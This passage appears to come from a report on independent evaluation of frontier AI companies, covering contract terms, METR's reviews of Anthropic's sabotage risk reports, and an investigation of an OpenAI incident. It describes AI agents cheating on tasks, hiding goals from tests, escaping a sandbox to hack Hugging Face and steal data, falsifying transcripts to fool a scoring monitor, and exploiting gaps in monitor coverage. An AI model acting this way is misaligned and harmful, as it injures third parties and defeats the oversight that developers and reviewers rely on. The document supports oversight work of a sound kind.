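Redactions are harder to agree on, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments. Suppose a reviewer finds that a company's monitoring software checks only 2% of its AI agents' work and never checks tasks that take less than a minute. Readers need the 2% figure to judge the risk, but publishing the one-minute rule would help attackers avoid the monitor. A fair redaction would remove the rule, keep the figure and state that the monitor has a predictable gap.

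OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded reviewer sees is non-public, so these grounds are much wider than those in the letter. Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it usefully rules out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

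Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this restriction, since the results could show rivals how much progress it has made. But internal models can be the most capable ones, and they work closest to the company's own systems. The parties could have agreed to delay publishing these results until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever came first.

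Readers of a redacted report should at least know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of a review "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Granting this right reveals few company secrets, so a refusal would be a bad sign. Reviewers would help readers most by also saying whether the missing material made the company look better or worse. A reviewer who has seen the full text can judge whether the cuts were justified, as METR has done for Anthropic.

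### Settling disagreements

If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also contact the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so the executives cannot hide a bad result from the directors who oversee safety.

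The committee is independent of the executives but still part of OpenAI, and Transluce mentions no appeal beyond it. Before the review starts, both sides could choose a neutral expert, bound to secrecy, to decide whether a disputed passage meets the agreed grounds for redaction.

The contract should also say whether the tester can publish if the company does not decide in time. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, a tester cannot publish without written approval, so the company can block a report by not replying. If the contract instead allows publication 30 days after the company receives the draft, the company has to raise a specific objection within that time to prevent it.

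### The fear of leaks to rivals

The companies reasonably fear that embedded reviewers will carry know-how to rivals, since a valuable training method may be simple enough to remember without notes. But the companies' own employees know more and also move to rivals.

Reuters reports that two measures are under discussion: letting a company's employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

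Observers would make it harder for reviewers to take documents, but they would also learn what the reviewers suspected, and staff would speak less freely in front of them. A company could get much of the benefit by logging which files reviewers open, and could leave interviews unobserved.

If a ban on working at two companies applies only to individuals, a reviewing organisation can send a separate team to each. If it applies to whole organisations, METR could not place staff at several developers at once, and few other groups have the skills to replace it. An organisation-wide ban would also leave each reviewer dependent on one company, which would reduce the risk of leaks but increase the pressure to be lenient.

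Waiting periods between jobs are less burdensome. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the rules for its pilots. A wait before a reviewer can join a rival reduces the risk of leaks, and a wait before joining the company under review would make it harder for that company to reward a favorable report with a job.

### The pressure to be lenient

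David Duvenaud, who signed the letter and once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*) that reviewers "have to be protected from retaliation". A company can retaliate without suing, by not inviting the reviewer back. Even government bodies can lose access, as the UK AI Security Institute did. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing, and that OpenAI might withhold new models too. Neither refusal is known to be a punishment for past findings, but a small non-profit deciding how to word a report could reasonably worry about losing access.

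Personal and financial ties add to the pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to the industry through their donors and staff. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Goodfire has a larger potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but owners who might one day receive such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

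These ties show that reviewers have a motive to be lenient, which is weaker evidence than a finding that one of them was. Much of the relevant expertise comes from the companies, and a rule against anyone who had ever worked at one would exclude many of the best reviewers. Reviewers also publish unwelcome results, such as the UK institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Transluce said publicly that its access was "not comparable" to the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. Leniency is harder to detect when a reviewer chooses a safer question or a milder adjective, because no reader of the final report would notice the choice.

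### Who else could choose and pay

Public or pooled funding would let a reviewer publish a harsh report without losing income, but the company could still refuse the reviewer access to its next model. If a third party assigned reviewers to companies, a reviewer would no longer need to please a company to be chosen. This would work only if a law or binding agreement required companies to admit the reviewers assigned to them.

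An industry standards body might provide that agreement. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees, and it can fine them or expel them from the industry.

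A body with similar powers could collect fees from every developer, assign the reviewers and penalise a company that denied them access. One developer's displeasure would then matter much less. But if the developers jointly controlled the body, they could set lenient standards, so its governing board would need a majority from outside the industry. The body would also need the power to act on bad results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as mandatory fixes.

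Elon Musk proposed that rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a strong incentive to look for them, so leniency would be less of a worry unless they agreed to go easy on each other. However, companies most want to keep their secrets from rivals. The method might therefore work for queries to a finished model, but it is unlikely to work for embedded reviews.

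Of these remedies, having reviewers assigned by a body the companies do not control most reduces the pressure to be lenient. No such body existed by early December 2026. Until one does, multi-year contracts are the best substitute, because a reviewer with three years of guaranteed access can write a harsh report in the first year without losing access for the other two.

### OpenAI's terms and the AEF-1 standard

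Reviewers have also tried to standardise the terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the standard represents the reviewers' side of the negotiation. The September letter gives AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and lists work by METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early uses. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

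OpenAI's 2025 terms mainly protect the company's information, while the forum's documents mainly protect the reviewer's independence. The pilots fall between them.

| | OpenAI's published terms, 2025 | The forum's letter and AEF-1 | OpenAI's pilots, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | OpenAI approves it in writing | Reviewer has full editorial control | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions |
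| Grounds for cuts | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | Critical interests only, for a limited time | Non-public information, but for Apollo not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Terms of the review | Confidential | Public | Public, at least in outline |
| Payment | Offered to all, never dependent on results | Never dependent on results | None for Transluce |
| Conflicts of interest | No rules in the published excerpts | AEF-1 checks employment and requires disclosure of ownership by competitors | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff |

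*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), also by Bak-Coleman, lists gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up a group to evaluate the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

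Most of these gaps would be easy to close by asking reviewers to declare more, such as all work for AI companies in the past three years, any job offers, relatives' shareholdings and donors' major investments. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage, is harder to answer. Disclosing this conflict does not help much, because every reviewer who hopes to return has it.

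### A checklist for readers

A review can be independent and still poor. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a good assessment should disclose about its methods, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the techniques for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. To judge independence, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

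1. Who chose the reviewer, and could the company reject individual staff?
2. Who paid, and does the reviewer do other business with the company?
3. Have the reviewers recently worked for the company or a rival, do they or their relatives own shares, and has anyone offered them a job?
4. Who chose the questions, the models and the records, and which requests did the company refuse?
5. Could the company block or change the report, and on what grounds?
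6. Does the report mark its redactions and explain how they affect the conclusions?
7. Who had the final say in disagreements?
8. Could the company end the reviewer's access after a harsh report?

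## Checking a company's risk reports and safety procedures

After agreeing on terms with the company, the reviewer often starts with a document the company has written about itself. Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case, because METR has reviewed several and described how it did so.

The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, who wrote it as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR examined the pilot in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed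 in May, on the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research |
| Unpublished material | Unredacted draft, draft internal review, sample test data, evidence behind an earlier safety decision | Unredacted draft, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review, plus the March material |
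| Time from first documents to publication | About ten weeks | About four weeks | About nine weeks |
| METR's verdict | Agrees | Agrees, but finds several subclaims weak | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion all three times. Readers learn more from how it got there.

### Listing the claims and their evidence

A risk report is a long argument, so the reviewer first writes out its claims. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic described eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It then made four general claims that would make all eight unlikely:

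1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
2. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and other checks for such goals, found none in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Limits on the model's abilities, together with security and monitoring, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

The reviewer notes the evidence for each claim and what else depends on that evidence. METR found that Anthropic's case against three of the eight routes relied on the alignment assessment. It doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, partly because models can recognise tests, so it only "mostly agreed" with Anthropic about those three. A reviewer who took the routes one at a time could easily have treated this shared weakness as three small, separate problems.

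The list can also reveal a missing claim. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies. METR pointed out that this argument would be much less convincing if another major developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, and wanted Anthropic to list among its key assumptions that no major developer was doing so.

It helps to ask, for each piece of evidence, which result would have changed the conclusion. METR often couldn't tell from the pilot report, because Anthropic listed several reasons for a claim without saying which mattered most.

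### Requesting unpublished material

Some claims depend on facts that only the company knows. During the pilot, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether the model had ever underperformed on purpose during training, and whether METR had seen the model's full chain of thought. METR also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to Anthropic employees, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

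One item concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still act on them. Monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the problem. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

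Anthropic's first answer was wrong, though nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive METR. METR found the error by asking a second question. A reviewer should therefore ask how the company knows each important answer, and should not accept a "yes" without an explanation.

In 2026 the questions were more specific. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one because of this and other details.

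Opus 4.6 had scored unusually well on a test of whether it could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

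### Questioning staff

METR also asked to interview employees to compare their beliefs with the company's checklist answers. It wanted staff who had not seen those answers, since others might repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

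One interview is weak evidence because an engineer who works on monitoring, for example, may know nothing about how another team trained the model. A reviewer needs to interview at least one person about each important subject.

A company's surveys of its own staff need checking too. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

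METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If someone had misunderstood the question and wrongly chosen "unlikely", nobody would have corrected the mistake.
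- The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- METR's earlier experiments had shown that developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

One of the five also never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

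METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even without pressure, the selective follow-up is a problem because it could only move the result in one direction.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Anthropic based that argument on the model's inability to fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

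### Testing what can be tested

Where possible, a reviewer should get evidence that does not come from the company. METR had already measured the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's models could complete. During those tests, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. These results show that the newer model still misbehaves, which made METR less confident that Anthropic's assessment had caught every problem. They don't prove that the newer model cheats more, because METR used different software and different checks for the two models.

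METR could not test all of Anthropic's claims. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power it had used to train each new model. METR also considered running Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaviour by AI agents, but the collection did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

Reviewers need to test safety procedures as well as ask about them, because a company may not know that a procedure has failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document of that name, describes a gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so if reviewers had asked, its staff would have honestly said that the filter was working. METR had not reviewed the document's sections on those weapons.

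A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and found weaknesses in it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR thought these weaknesses would have been very hard for models of the time to exploit.

The share of work a monitor checks also matters. In its March review, METR recommended raising the coverage of one monitoring system for Anthropic's coding agent from 10% to nearly 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions, an agent that misbehaves in five sessions has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding every check. At that level of coverage, finding no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred, unless any misbehaviour would be frequent.

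### Judging the redactions

Anthropic let METR compare the full reports with the versions meant for the public. METR judged the cuts by four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove? | Small technical details about training, differences between models, and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Yes | Broadly, but two labels were imprecise |
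| Balance | Do the company's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes | Yes, although part of one passage could be public |
| Materiality | Do the cuts affect the reviewer's disagreements with the company? | Two cuts mattered to METR's assessment | Little influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could see which parts of the argument were missing evidence. In March, one passage was imprecisely labeled as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. The correction is small, but it matters because readers who cannot see the passage must rely on the label.

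The most useful criterion for readers is materiality, meaning whether the removed information matters to the report's conclusions. In the pilot, Anthropic removed its estimate of the increase in computing power between models, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed both pieces of information to judge the models' abilities, but it accepted the cuts. At METR's request, Anthropic described what it had removed.

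These criteria apply only to text the company wrote and then redacted. The automated-research section that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, but it relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including the survey questions. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that evidence. A report with no redactions can therefore be less open than one with many, so reviewers should add a fifth question about what the company left out.

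### Stating agreement claim by claim

METR rated each major claim in the report on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. A single verdict on the whole report would have hidden most of what METR found. It called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to affect the main conclusion, significant if it created real doubt about a claim, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. METR made no critical objections in any of the three reviews.

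| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's objection | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Concealing a bad motive may be simple and require no written reasoning | Mostly agrees |
| October 2025 | Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | The model may have recognised the tests for such goals | Mostly agrees |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment | Test scenarios look artificial, and the assessment missed some milder misbehaviour | Uncertain |
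| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing it down | Nobody had measured this with strong enough methods | Agrees with the broader claim about safeguards |
| May 2026 | Being unable to fully automate research makes the risk low | Partial automation could also speed up research dangerously | Uncertain |

METR doubted these claims but accepted the conclusions for other reasons. In the pilot, it thought Opus 4 was too limited to be very dangerous even if some of Anthropic's tests had missed something. In 2026, it also relied on what had happened since the release. In March, it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone.

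That later experience is reasonable evidence, but someone reviewing a model before release does not have it. Given Anthropic's evidence about automated research, such a reviewer might well have had to withhold agreement.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its reports in response to the reviews. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. After the March revision, METR dropped another 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them.

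In May, METR updated its review based on the changes it expected. It dropped one minor issue, and it dropped one significant issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result.

METR published its reviews of both the original and final versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, because publishing only the final review would have made Anthropic's first draft look better than it was. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original draft. METR did the same in May. This is a good practice because the original draft shows how well the company assesses itself without help.

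Most of the changes improved the reports but did not directly make the models safer. Pressure on the chain of thought may be an exception, since METR noted that Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce it in future models. A reviewer should keep separate lists of corrections to the text and changes to the company's practice, and check the second list at the next review.

### The Frontier Risk Report

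Reviews of a single model soon go out of date. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already built. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published the same month, instead assessed the risk from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the confidential facts that METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

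METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. According to METR, the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.
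- **Motive.** When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work.

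METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The pilot's terms limit what readers can conclude from it. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without METR saying so, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also says its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies,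 so readers learn something about the industry but very little about which company has the weakest safeguards.

### Reviewing an argument and building an independent one

When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had already chosen which eight routes to catastrophe to consider and what evidence to present. METR could criticise those choices, but it was still answering the company's questions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question, ran its own tests and built its own case.

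In November 2026 METR published both kinds of work on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

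In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the independent assessment, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and including other companies'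 models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the result was limited to well-defined tasks. Many research tasks are not well defined, and METR could not say how far the result applied to them.

An independent case can be harder for readers to check than a review of a published argument. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where important evidence was missing, but readers had to take much of its judgement on trust. In the earlier reviews, readers could at least compare METR's objections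 with Anthropic's published argument.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Doing so would also reveal which investigators are competent. The November assessment only partly met that standard.

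Company-written risk reports are still worth reviewing. They commit a company to specific claims that outsiders can later hold it to, and reviewing one takes less access and fewer staff than an independent investigation. But a reviewer who has only the report can do little more than test its logic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight.

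### How much assurance the reviews provide

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a review's result deserves. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a reviewer can see.

The last column below illustrates how a reviewer at each level might check the claim that training put little pressure on the chain of thought.

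| Level | What the reviewer can establish | Status in January 2026 | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and a suggested baseline for frontier AI | Ask the company and follow up on its answer |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies | Read the training code and interview several engineers |
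| AAL-3 | Risks across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | Compare the code with complete training records |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the reviewer in any way that matters | Not yet feasible | Verify that nobody has altered or withheld records |

METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports belong at AAL-1. Each dealt mainly with particular models and depended on answers METR could not fully verify. METR did find one wrong answer about the chain of thought, but only because Anthropic investigated honestly when asked. A company that wanted to lie could have repeated its first answer. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication in the two 2026 reviews, though it did not use that right. The lightweight review of the August report is at the bottom of AAL-1 at best, since METR had no evidence from the company beyond the report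 itself.

The Frontier Risk Report falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR went beyond AAL-1 by looking at companies' internal use of AI and testing their best models itself. But it focused on one kind of risk, and the companies supplied the information about their monitoring and training.

The November assessment came closer to AAL-2 in its access to records and staff, but it covered only one question at one company. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse requests for information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. If the team can choose which records to read and can examine safety across the company, its next review could reach AAL-2.

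Three of the scale's many authors work at METR, so METR helped define the levels that readers might use to judge it. However, the scale does not make METR look good, because even the best reviews of the time are placed on the lowest level.

Brundage and colleagues also want every review to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. METR partly does this by naming the models or dates its reviews cover and promising an update if Anthropic's published report differs in important ways. A reader should check those limits first, because even a careful review provides no assurance about a model the reviewer did not consider.

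## Investigating an incident from inside the company

In August 2026, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked inside OpenAI to investigate an incident. METR's reviews of risk reports, by contrast, mostly concerned harm that had not happened.

In early July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board, got onto the internet and pooled their efforts. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they broke into internal systems and took private data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI found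 evidence that its agents were responsible and told Hugging Face.

### The terms

No law required OpenAI to admit investigators, and California's SB 53 did not even require it to report the break-in, which had caused no known injury. The investigators therefore worked under an agreement they reached with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It limited them to seven questions:

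1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence came from the last week. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

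The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because each visit revealed gaps in the evidence.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A draft that warned against confident conclusions |
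| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of it |

### Why AI had to read the evidence

A transcript records what an agent read, reasoned and did. To get through all 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day. The pace needed was higher in practice, because OpenAI supplied roughly 1,200 of them for the last visit, which lasted two days. Reading those would have meant 200 per person per day.

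Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. Copies of it searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, then picked out passages and wrote summaries. The investigators read some of the original passages themselves. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check thoroughly.

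### What the evidence could establish

The investigation's strongest findings were about the scale of the attack and the order of events. The message board showed when agents shared stolen login details and how quickly others joined in, and the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

The investigators could also report the agents' stated motives. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had mentioned wanting access to the scoring software or information about it, and 89 solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the scoring software as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

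Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers. They held off submitting them because they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked another company partly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI was not actually using.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to any of the misconduct, and none of them alerted one.

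These findings describe the agents' behaviour but not its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had benign reasons. The right remedy depends on the reason. A simple text filter might stop a mistake, but a model that is deliberately subverting its developer will get round the filter.

To find the cause, investigators can change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, they could give the agents only solvable tasks, or remove the messages urging them to join the attack. The August investigators could not do this with the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just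 broken out of a test, but it prevented the most informative experiments.

### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI's staff had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their writers in those transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

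OpenAI then used a much simpler search to collect the transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. To test this larger collection, the investigators tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable source of six more, leaving one unexplained. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. One miss in 100 is consistent with that, but a sample this size cannot rule out a true figure close to 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The test could not detect agents that took part without posting anything.

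The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators had thought a recurring word was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

### Checking for altered transcripts

On the last visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents' written reasoning suggested they were trying to fool the scoring software, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to fool people.

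All the successful falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or more extensive ones and found none. They thought agents capable of hiding all trace of their tampering would probably have left some cruder attempts along the way. The argument is plausible, but their search had missed at least one obvious case they knew about from other evidence, so it could easily have missed a subtle one.

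The message board could have been altered too. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed. However, by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. The investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy and could say only that significant changes were unlikely.

### Checking the AI readers

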